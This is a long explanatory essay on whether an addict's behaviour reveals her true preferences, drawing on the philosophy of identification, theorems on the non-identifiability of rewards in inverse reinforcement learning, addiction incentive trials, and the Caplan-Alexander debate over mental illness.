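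Even a calm, honest judgment can be worse than the inclination it opposes. Nomy Arpaly, in an argument discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, describes Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and sad, discounts these feelings each time she reviews her plans, and one day quits on impulse, against her own judgment. Her talents do not suit a career in chemistry, and she felt as she did for good reasons that she had left out of her deliberation. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgment is just another belief. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly, since she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides could be right, because the reply concerns how she reasoned, while an observer who wants to know what is good for Emily also has to ask whether her conclusion was correct.

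Gorman raises a different problem for both Frankfurt and Watson. A student decides to study for an exam, judges that studying is best, and wants to act on her desire to study, but goes to a party instead. On either theory, going to the party seems like something that happened to her, as if she had a compulsion. Most people would say that going also expressed who she is. Gorman draws on Chandra Sripada's idea that the self is a "mosaic", in which even a person's most basic commitments can conflict. If that is right, Nora may not have one true preference for an observer to uncover.

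### Whether contentment settles the matter

Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) traces two later versions of Frankfurt's answer to Watson. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compares a person who endorses a desire to someone checking a sum. She could repeat the calculation for ever, but at some point she accepts the answer without reservation, confident that further checks would only confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because no conflict or doubt remains. Likewise, a person who decides without reservation in favour of a desire makes it fully her own. But Rostbøll notes that people can make decisions they are not satisfied with and do not identify with. Nora has decided to stop many times, and she may not have identified with some of those decisions even as she made them.

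In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt therefore dropped the appeal to decision and held instead that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it and is satisfied with endorsing it. Being satisfied requires only "having no interest in making changes". This stops the regress, since it takes no further judgment, choice or desire. An observer can also look for signs that Nora is restless about her own attitude to drinking or at ease with it.

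Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt's satisfied person has come to closely resemble his wanton, who also has no interest in changing his desires. He argues that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but is not sufficient, because it matters how the satisfaction came about. A person's contentment does not show that she is free if it simply happened to her, or if she is content only because she could not have been otherwise. Watson had similarly suggested in his introduction to the anthology that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires. He admitted that his own theory faces the same problem, since conditioning could presumably shape people's values too.

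Suppose Nora gives up trying after ten more years. She stops telling people she wants to quit, no longer minds the craving, and says when asked that she is happy as she is. By Frankfurt's later standard, the preference for wine may now be her own. She may have thought it over and decided she had been too hard on herself, or she may have stopped wanting to quit because she had failed too often. To tell which, an observer would have to know what she had tried in those ten years and whether she would turn down an easy way to quit.

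## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Several mathematical results show that watching Nora for longer would not be enough to reveal what she wants. An observer could know exactly what she would do in every possible situation, including what she would say when asked and whether she would accept an easy way to quit, and still be unable to deduce what she wants from that knowledge alone.

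The results concern inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent values from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which describes in numbers what the agent should value, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The numbers are easy to choose for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but not for cleaning a table. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse method, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

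Econometricians had developed similar methods independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that both fields assume people act to maximise their expected reward, given what they believe. The assumption can work well. Rawat and Rust think the largest published application is a program that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A driver who takes the longer road usually has a reason, such as traffic or scenery. But an observer who makes the same assumption about Nora has accepted the hidden-preference reading before looking at the evidence for it.

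To leave room for the other reading, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, describes what she values. The planner, *p*, turns those values into actions, with all its errors and limits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, *p*(*R*) = *π*, which specifies what she does in every situation. The hidden-preference reading attributes Nora's drinking to her reward function, and the lack-of-power reading to her planner.

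### Two models of Nora's evenings

Suppose that in Model A, Nora gets a reward of 2 from drinking and 1 from abstaining, and her planner makes no errors. She drinks because 2 is more than 1. In Model B, she gets 1 from drinking and 3 from abstaining, but when the wine is in front of her, an impulse adds 3 to the pull of drinking. The impulse belongs to her planner and gives her no reward. She drinks because 1 + 3 is more than 3.

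Now suppose the doctor offers her a bonus for abstaining, measured in the same units. She abstains in Model A if 1 plus the bonus is more than 2, and in Model B if 3 plus the bonus is more than 4. In both models she switches once the bonus exceeds 1, so the doctor learns how large a bonus she needs but not why she has been drinking.

Counting how often Nora drinks doesn't help either. Many methods assume that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. In the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values and on a number that sets how random the choices are. In both models, the pull of drinking exceeds the pull of abstaining by 1, so with a typical setting for the randomness, Nora drinks on 73 per cent of evenings. If the bonus is 2, she drinks on 27 per cent.

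*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that more records of this kind cannot help. Suppose Nora's shopping and drinking records would look the same under either model, but her assistant program should order wine if Model A is true and leave it out if Model B is true. Whatever rule the program follows, its chances of ordering wine and of leaving it out add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the two cases it is right no more than half the time. The proof covers only passive observation. A reliable statement from Nora, a well-chosen intervention or a justified assumption could still separate the two cases.

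One such intervention is to make Nora an offer the day before: a neighbour could take the wine away for the evening. This would be a commitment device, an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. In Model A she would get 1 without the wine instead of 2 with it, so she would refuse even if the neighbour charged nothing. In Model B she does not yet feel the impulse. She compares getting 3 without the wine to getting 1 with it, so she would pay up to 2 to have it taken away.

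| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wine within reach, no bonus | Drinks (2 against 1) | Drinks (4 against 3) |
| Bonus of 2 for abstaining | Abstains (3 against 2) | Abstains (5 against 4) |
| Offer the day before to remove the wine | Pays nothing | Pays up to 2 |

If Nora pays, Model A as it stands is wrong. But a defender of Model A can add a wish to look committed, worth 3 to her when she hands over the bottle. She then gets 1 + 3 = 4 by giving up the wine and 2 by keeping it, so she would pay up to 2, as in Model B. If the neighbour makes the offer in secret, the defender can say that Nora wants to think of herself as committed. Each model now uses three numbers, and their predictions match on every line of the table.

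If abstaining in the evening satisfied the same wish, it would be worth 4 and she would stop drinking. The defender therefore has to say that handing over a bottle feels like a show of commitment but leaving it on the shelf does not. That is hard to believe, but the doubt comes from what people already think about such wishes, not from her choices, which fit both models equally well.

Defenders of Model B can similarly reply that Nora would pay the neighbour only if she foresaw the impulse. If she expects to abstain anyway, she sees no reason to pay, so her refusal does not refute Model B.

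### Any reward function can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalizes the defender's trick. They assume the observer already knows Nora's whole policy. That policy can include her answers to offers made in advance and in secret, and her reactions can depend on everything that has happened before. By Theorem 1, for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

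The one-line proof uses a planner *p* that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. For example, if someone claims that Nora values nothing except ironing, a planner that produces her usual evenings whatever she values makes the claim fit everything she does. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce *π* does so for at least one reward function, which is true by definition.

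Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is, but it shows that the observer must assume something about Nora's planner before her behaviour can narrow down her reward function. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all of Nora's rewards, or adding 10 to each, does not change how she ranks her options. Two reward functions may lead to the same action in one environment and different actions in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an error-free agent in enough environments. Errors in the planner create an ambiguity that can remain even after an observer has watched the agent in every environment.

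Failing to identify a person's reward function can also harm her. Regret is the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function. If Nora's behaviour rules out no reward function, any order her assistant program places could lead to that much regret.

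### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of the theories that fit their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule need not exclude a planner that ignores its input and happens to reproduce Nora's evenings, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

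They then describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy but make no sense as accounts of a person:

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless. Nora wants nothing at all.
- The reward function gives 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Nora wants to hand over the bottle on Monday and wants to drink on Tuesday, each for its own sake, and she never makes a mistake.
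- The reward function gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Everything Nora does is a mistake.

Any pair that fits Nora's behaviour already contains her policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three strange pairs, so the code for each is at most slightly longer than the code for the simplest pair that fits. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign, take little space. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, but they would first need to know which pair was sensible.

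A fourth pair is more troubling because it can be as detailed as the true one. It reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner reverses the signs back before doing anything else, so the behaviour does not change. Applied to Model B, this gives Nora −1 for drinking and −3 for abstaining, and a planner that pursues the opposite of what she values, with the same impulse towards wine. A program that served this version of Nora would try to stop her from ever abstaining. The reversed pair takes about as long to describe as the original, since a search for the smallest number takes no more code than a search for the largest.

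Given the assumption about the language, these results prove that the strange pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that a sensible account of Nora is much more complicated, but they label this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments rather than a proof.

One argument is that human errors are full of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for that person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments about rationality vary too much to follow simply from behaviour. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about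 gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people value from what they do, and have not found one.

The arguments are suggestive but incomplete. Nora's behaviour is also complicated, so a sensible account of her could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. If her brain really does combine certain wants with certain limits, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The strange pairs would then have to include that program and a little more, making them slightly longer than the sensible one.

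A sensible account, however, also specifies which of Nora's actions are errors and how serious they are. Her policy does not contain that information in any obvious form, so the account must be longer unless a short calculation can recover it from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation or proved that none exists. The reversed pair is a problem in either case, because it contains as much detail about her errors as the original pair.

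Changing the definition of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the strange pairs still do well if the measure also counts running time, provided that the planner can read the reward function's code. Favouring simple reward functions would favour the Nora who wants nothing, and favouring simple planners would favour the Nora who never errs. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complicated would exclude all three strange pairs, but it would presumably admit pairs that use one of them in half of Nora's situations and another in the rest.

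### Assumptions about what counts as an error

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as an error, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. For example, assuming that an urge is an error if it appears only when the bottle is in sight favours Model B, while assuming that an adult values what she does year after year favours Model A.

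Some assumptions that sound purely factual imply a judgment about what is best for someone like Nora. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It assumes that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero as she learns. In the simplest setting, an observer can then do nearly as well as she does by always guessing that her latest choice is the best one. But the observer can't tell how much better that choice is than the others without a stronger assumption about how her estimates and choices improve. If Nora learns in this way and has been drinking for twenty years, drinking is best for her. Anyone who favours Model B has to deny that she is this kind of learner.

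People routinely judge that someone is acting against their own interests, and they often agree with one another. Since the theorems apply to human observers as well as to programs, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A program might need only a few of these assumptions. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong rejects both the view that the theorem has no practical importance and the view that it makes all knowledge of other minds impossible. In his optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and the program can then interpret everything people have written about their wants and failings.

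Without such a start, the writing is more behaviour. If a theory assumes Nora is always rational, it can treat "I want to stop" as something she says in the doctor's office for a purpose, like a dishonest politician's speech. In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few examples are not enough. The program would sort the labelled cases correctly but misjudge the next one, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. He thinks anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a taste.

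Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, suggested using the gap between words and deeds as evidence. If people approve of one thing and do another while their preferences stay the same, the difference must come from bias. Nora's statements and her drinking would then be two distorted measurements of the same values, and a program could compare them to estimate the distortions. This might reduce the number of assumptions the program needs, but the program would still have to decide which measurement is distorted and by what. A defender of the hidden-preference reading will say that Nora's approval of sobriety is the distorted one, because other people are listening.

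It is also risky to assume too readily that people are making errors. If Model B is correct, a program that maximises Nora's reward gains 2 every time it locks the cupboard, whether she agrees or not. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot maximising an irrational person's reward would take control away from that person. They add that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination. If Nora minds having someone else run her evenings, her reward function has to include that too.

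### Evidence from the brain and from evolution

The theorems concern what can be learned from a policy, so they do not rule out learning more by looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is very unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls.

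Alice may want to win the money, having worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him and thinks a large win would flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two Alices have exactly opposite reward functions but make the same move. Neither plans badly, but they estimate Bob's hand differently. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called when she was likely to win or when she was likely to lose.

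But the reader of the code relies on labels such as "chance of winning", and neurons have no labels. Suppose a scan shows a circuit in Nora's brain that becomes active when she sees the bottle and makes her reach for it. In Model A this circuit is her liking for wine, and in Model B it is the impulse. Steven Byrnes, another reader of Armstrong's essay, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would also want a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

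Brain evidence could still narrow the choice considerably. It could show that Nora does not work like the planner that ignores its input, and that the circuit for reaching is separate from the one that registers pleasure. Someone who already accepted that values are connected with pleasure, or with calm judgment, could then use the scan to decide between the models. But that person would have supplied the normative assumption, and the scan would have shown what follows from it.

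Researchers who study "resource rationality" explain many apparent errors as good uses of limited time and attention. If Nora's planner was a sensible design for the environments in which it evolved, biologists might work out that design, use it as an independent standard, and subtract its effects from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard in practice and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A couple who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about what they want. In Jimenez Gomez's model of self-control, evolution gives the deliberate part of the mind values that differ from evolution's own, so explaining how those values arose does not settle which values an observer should serve.

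### When the kind of error is known

An observer might accept all this and still assume a specific planner for Nora. A popular assumption comes from research on time inconsistency, which means ranking two options one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes. Most work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which gives a reward *t* steps away the weight *γ<sup>t</sup>* for some fixed number *γ*. Someone who discounts this way never reverses her ranking just because time has passed. Many experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + *kt*). This formula fits Ainslie's finding about nearby rewards.

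*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the reversal with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to the person before they buy the membership, so they prefer it to going home. Once they have paid and the exercise is next, continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they prefer to go home.

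Her behaviour depends on how she deals with the reversal. A resolute person sticks to her first plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home and doesn't buy. In this example all three have the same values and the same discounting.

Even if the observer knows that the person is naive and knows her exact discount function, her values can be unclear. Suppose her rewards are instead 1 for having a membership, 2 for exercising, and −6 for the after-effects, perhaps because she has a bad knee. At the counter, exercising later adds 2/2 − 6/3 = −1, so she plans to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1, so she goes home. She makes the same choices as the first person, by the same margins, so even the frequency of random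 slips would match.

A friend who made both people exercise would help the first and harm the second. If all rewards count equally regardless of when they arrive, the first person does best by exercising, for a total of 13. The second does best by keeping the membership without exercising, because exercising would bring her total to −3.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps and in which actions affect what happens next. Suppose a person discounts the next step, relative to the present, by a different amount than some exponential rule does. Then for any reward function she might have, another would produce the same behaviour in her but recommend a different policy under the exponential rule. Unlimited data from that environment would not distinguish the two. Programs that fit biases and preferences together therefore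 need some further restriction on what people can value, even when they model the right kind of bias.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice nobody knows a person's discount rate exactly, and published estimates vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that under the standard models a small mistake about the planner can cause a large mistake about the reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, at which the inferred reward function is almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, such as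 the chance that a first glass leads to a second.

The reason is that large rewards can cancel each other and leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a woman abstains from wine because she prefers abstaining by 1, and she multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.90, but an observer assumes 0.91. A reward function that adds to her true rewards a gain of 1,000 for drinking tonight and a loss of 1,099 tomorrow would still fit her behaviour, because 1,099 × 0.91 is almost exactly 1,000. At the correct rate, the loss is worth only 989 tonight, which leaves 11 in favour of drinking and only 1 against. A program that learned this reward function and later used the correct rate would urge her to drink, even though she prefers not to.

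The theorem concerns what an observer can guarantee when any reward function is possible, including one that attaches implausibly large hidden gains and losses to an evening's drinking. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the worst cases, provided that the true reward function remains among them. Some mistakes are also harmless. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found that a wrong estimate of how random a Boltzmann-rational person is does not change the inferred ranking of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

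A model can also fit behaviour well because it represents a person's limitation as a preference. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who cannot attend to everything on the road, and an observer who assumes that they can. If one of them drives over a patch of ice without noticing it, the observer can explain this by adding a reward for driving on ice. Some plausible reward function may always be able to explain such behaviour, so the observer would see a good fit and no sign of the error.

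*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a more encouraging result for people whose mistakes are small. If a reward function close to the true one would explain the person's behaviour, and her choices are random in roughly the way the method assumes, then the learned reward function works about as well in a new setting as she would, apart from the usual estimation error. Nora's mistake in Model B is too large for this result to apply. A method that leaves out her impulse infers that she prefers drinking by 1, when she actually prefers abstaining by 2. Even when the result does apply, it doesn't guarantee that the program will do better than the person it learned from.

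## Experiments that raise the stakes

One way to find out whether Nora can stop drinking is to make the consequences of drinking much worse and see whether she stops. Caplan (2006) used this idea in *The Economics of Szasz* to defend Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Caplan argued that most of the conditions psychiatrists treat, including alcoholism, are unusual preferences, not limits on what a person can do.

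### Budget sets and the gun-to-the-head test

Consumer theory explains a person's choices by their budget set and their preferences. The budget set contains every combination of goods and activities they can manage with their money, time and strength, and their preferences rank those combinations. Caplan gives the example of someone who divides 24 hours between walking and resting. If they catch flu, they cover less ground in each hour of walking, and if they are very ill they may collapse after a few miles. The flu removes some combinations from their budget set, whatever they prefer.

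Caplan argues that alcoholism doesn't remove any options from a person's budget set. In his view, an alcoholic could stay sober and keep his job, but he prefers drinking to keeping the job. Caplan calls a preference extreme if few people share or condone it and it has large consequences for the person's life. He thinks people with extreme preferences are usually at least as consistent as anyone else. As in his whiskey example, he treats drinkers' regret as an excuse that can spare them both disapproval and legal penalties.

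This is the hidden-preference reading, but Caplan is less sure that it applies to someone like Nora. He allows that a model of self-control problems might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit. His clearest case is the heavy user who wants only to be left alone, whose words and actions already agree.

For ambiguous cases, he proposes a "gun-to-the-head test". If a change in incentives changes what people do, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. An alcoholic who stops drinking when someone points a gun at him was already able to stop, so his drinking was a preference. A paralysed man will not walk even at gunpoint, so his paralysis is a constraint.

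The test is less conclusive when the threat fails. If a man keeps drinking with a gun to his head, Caplan thinks he very likely cannot stop. But the man might instead have what economists call lexicographic preferences, which rank one thing so high that no amount of anything else makes up for losing it. In that case, he could stop but would rather die than go without a drink.

### Prices, payments and drug use

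Researchers can't threaten drinkers with death, but if a mild incentive changes their behavior, a stronger one presumably would too. Caplan cites Jan van Ours's study of opium in the Dutch East Indies between 1923 and 1938 as part of the evidence that people use less of a hard drug when its price rises. He also cites hospitals where psychiatric patients earn tokens for washing, joining group activities and following ward rules, then exchange them for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. These schemes have reduced threats and violence, and in some cases talk about delusions.

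Laboratory experiments offer drug users a choice between a drug and money. In *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration*, each volunteer first smoked a free 12 mg dose of cocaine to learn what was on offer. The volunteer then chose nine times between another dose and $5, and had to press the space bar repeatedly to receive either.

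In *The Impact of Disulfiram Treatment on the Reinforcing Effects of Cocaine*, 17 cocaine-dependent volunteers chose between infusions into a vein and increasing sums of money. They chose the infusion more often when it contained cocaine than when it contained only salt water. According to *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine*, addicted people in such experiments do not work or pay for cocaine when they expect it to be worth less to them, for example because the dose is smaller.

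The 17 volunteers adjusted their choices to what they would get, so they were not taking cocaine by reflex. But they were not seeking treatment, and choosing cocaine did not contradict any stated goal of stopping. Their choices therefore reveal little about people who say they want to stop and don't.

Treatment trials come closer to Nora's situation. In contingency management, a clinic tests patients for a drug and gives them money or prizes when the test is negative. *Financial Incentives for Substance Abstinence* (Phillips-Chantelois, Sharrad and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 39 randomised trials involving 27,845 participants. Financial incentives multiplied the odds of abstinence at the last follow-up by 1.93. If 10 in 100 patients were abstinent without incentives, about 18 in 100 would be abstinent with them. Thirty of the trials concerned nicotine. In the three alcohol trials,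 incentives multiplied the odds by 4.69, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.59 to 13.86.

Higher stakes can have a large effect and still leave most people's behaviour unchanged. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* cites a trial that offered smokers up to $750. After 12 months, 14.7 per cent of them had quit, compared with 5.0 per cent of smokers who received no offer. The money persuaded or enabled roughly one smoker in ten to quit, which shows that those smokers could. Caplan would expect many of the other 85 per cent to quit for a larger sum, but the trial does not show that they could have.

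*An implementation-focused process evaluation of an incentive intervention effectiveness trial* describes results from two clinics for American veterans. Alcohol-dependent patients who could earn rewards stayed abstinent for a median of 16 consecutive visits, compared with 9 for patients in usual care. The patients in usual care gave 11 negative samples, only 2 fewer than those who could earn rewards. So the rewards mostly turned scattered periods of sobriety into longer ones. The rewards had no significant effect on patients dependent on stimulants.

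The benefit often shrinks when the payments stop. *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* reviews five earlier meta-analyses and relies on the two of better quality. The paid groups did better by 0.54 standard deviations at the end of treatment, a medium-sized effect, but by only 0.08 at follow-up, which is close to zero. Other evidence is more favourable. In a cocaine trial described in *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder*, 12 weeks of incentives had a detectable benefit over an 18-month follow-up, and patients who also received cognitive behavioural therapy did best. Phillips-Chantelois and colleagues found that incentives still multiplied the odds of abstinence by 1.78 in follow-ups at 12 months or later, though some of those follow-ups may have come less than a year after the last payment.

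Both readings can explain either outcome. If Nora stops drinking while a clinic pays her to abstain and starts again when the payments end, she may have always preferred wine and given it up for the money. Or the money may have helped her resist a craving that is still there. If she stays sober, the craving may have faded, or she may have found that she likes sober evenings more than she expected.

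### Rational addiction and the happiness of smokers

Economists who study smoking have faced the same problem. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts weigh present pleasure against future harm, as other consumers do. In their model, each cigarette adds to a stock of addiction. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall but makes the next cigarette more valuable. Rational addicts consider both effects when deciding whether to smoke. They smoke less when the price rises, as real smokers do. American estimates suggest that a 10 per cent rise in price reduces smoking by about 5 or 6 per cent.

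But Gruber and Mullainathan point out in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2002) that smokers who lack self-control would also respond to the price. In a rival model by Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi, smokers are addicted in the same way but are time-inconsistent, because they give the present extra weight over everything later.

Suppose two people, Carl and Dina, each get 6 units of pleasure from a cigarette. Carl expects 5 units of harm later and gives it full weight, so he smokes. Dina expects 10 units but counts anything later at half its value. When the packet is in front of her, the harm feels like 5 units, so she smokes too. Now the government adds a tax that reduces the pleasure of each cigarette by 2 units. That leaves 4 units of pleasure, less than the 5 units of harm each of them feels, so both stop.

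The tax leaves Carl worse off by 1 unit, because he has lost a cigarette that would have given him 6 units of pleasure and 5 of harm. Dina has avoided a cigarette that would have done her 4 more units of harm than good. She would have welcomed the tax the day before, when the pleasure and the harm were both in the future and she discounted them equally. Yet Carl and Dina would both have stopped at any tax above 1 unit, just as Nora switched at the same bonus in both models of her evenings.

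Gruber and Mullainathan could not use smoking behaviour to tell the models apart, so they looked at how happy people said they were. They used survey answers from about 36,000 Americans between 1973 and 1998 and about 100,000 Canadians between 1985 and 1998. States and provinces had changed their cigarette taxes at different times. The surveys did not always ask about smoking, and taxes affect who smokes, so the economists estimated each person's probability of smoking from traits such as age, sex, education and income. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier or less happy relative to other people when the tax rose.

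People likely to smoke became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. Each extra cent of tax reduced the share who gave the unhappiest answers by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada, relative to people unlikely to smoke. By this estimate, a 10-cent rise removed about a tenth of the unhappiness among American smokers. Taxes on beer and petrol and general sales taxes had no such effect, so extra government spending probably doesn't explain the result.

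The effect is so large that it is hard to believe. A 50-cent tax would have reduced unhappiness among likely smokers as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top quarter. Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge that the effects are very large and suggest that their figures may understate how much income raises happiness.

A rational addict who quit because of a tax might also feel better once withdrawal was over. To test this, the researchers looked at changes between successive Canadian surveys and found that unhappiness among likely smokers fell soon after taxes rose. But the surveys were at least a year apart, which might be long enough for a rational smoker to recover.

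In contrast to earlier evidence, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) found that higher cigarette prices reduced the life satisfaction of likely smokers in 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. This does not restore support for the rational-addiction model, because time-inconsistent smokers who don't foresee their own lapses would also resent a tax. Smoking bans had little overall effect on satisfaction, but they raised it among smokers who wanted to quit, which suggests that their stated wish was more than an excuse.

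### Alice, Bob and the itch

The best-known criticism of Caplan's test came from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who compared two people in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015). Alice has depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She often calls in sick because she has no energy, can't concentrate when she does go to work, and spends her evenings in bed. Bob is an executive who works 14-hour days and trains for the Boston Marathon, but this week he has the flu. He leaves work early, can't concentrate, and lies in bed when he gets home.

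Alice and Bob behave alike for a week, and both would like to be working hard. Caplan says that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob has a constraint. Alexander concluded that Caplan was relying on assumptions about what caused their behaviour. Those assumptions could be wrong, since one theory holds that depression is a malfunction of the chemical signals that the immune system uses to make sick people rest.

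Alexander also described an alcoholic who gets sober and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a terrible day he gets drunk, is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and then goes back to his meetings. If he had only been hiding a preference for drinking, the meetings and the suicide attempt would have been an extraordinary effort to excuse one night that few people would have held against him.

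Caplan (2020), in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, answered that the gun-to-the-head test already covered Bob's case. He argued that flu affects both preferences and constraints, because when he is ill he can lift less weight and also doesn't feel like lifting any. People who are "sick of" their jobs, by contrast, have lost only the desire to work. He insisted that preferences and constraints cover every case, because anyone who does something either wanted to or had to.

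Like the alcoholic, people often feel remorse and wish they had different preferences. Judas felt guilty after betraying Jesus and hanged himself, but Caplan does not think this shows that Judas was ill. Drinkers who say they can't stop need not be engaged in elaborate deception, either. People who turn down an invitation say they can't come when they mean they don't want to, and it does not feel like lying. Nora may say "I can't stop" in the same way.

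Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that nobody with flu worries about how much they can lift. They mind feeling too tired and ill to face work, though most would get up if someone threatened to shoot them. Alexander once had a form of shingles that made him itch badly without a visible rash. He would have stopped scratching at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test shingles gave him a new preference for scratching, and a migraine would be a preference for lying in a dark room and groaning.

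He again contrasted urges with endorsed wishes, which he now called goals, and imagined a drinker whose goal of looking after his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200. The man acts on the stronger one, so he drinks. A drug reduces the urge to 180, and the friends he makes at Alcoholics Anonymous raise the goal to 120. Therapy adds 10 to the goal, and a warning from his boss, a $20,000 pledge that he will lose if he drinks, and a book about self-control each add 20. The goal is now 190 and the urge 180, so he stays sober. Later a friend dies, which adds 20 to the urge, and he stops going to meetings, which takes 20 off the goal. The goal is then 170 and the urge 200, so he drinks again.

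The numbers are invented, but the boss's warning and the pledge are incentives that help keep him sober, even though he never endorsed his drinking. The bonus worked on Nora in Model B in much the same way.

In a later essay, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines a demon that threatens to kill him unless he runs farther than his usual 5 km. Under worse and worse threats he manages 7.1 km, then collapses before reaching 7.2. By Caplan's test, he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 km and was unable to run the rest. Yet the last stretch he ran was hard in the same way as the stretch he could not run. Caplan is right that no threat will work beyond some point, but the example shows that people can be struggling badly long before they reach it.

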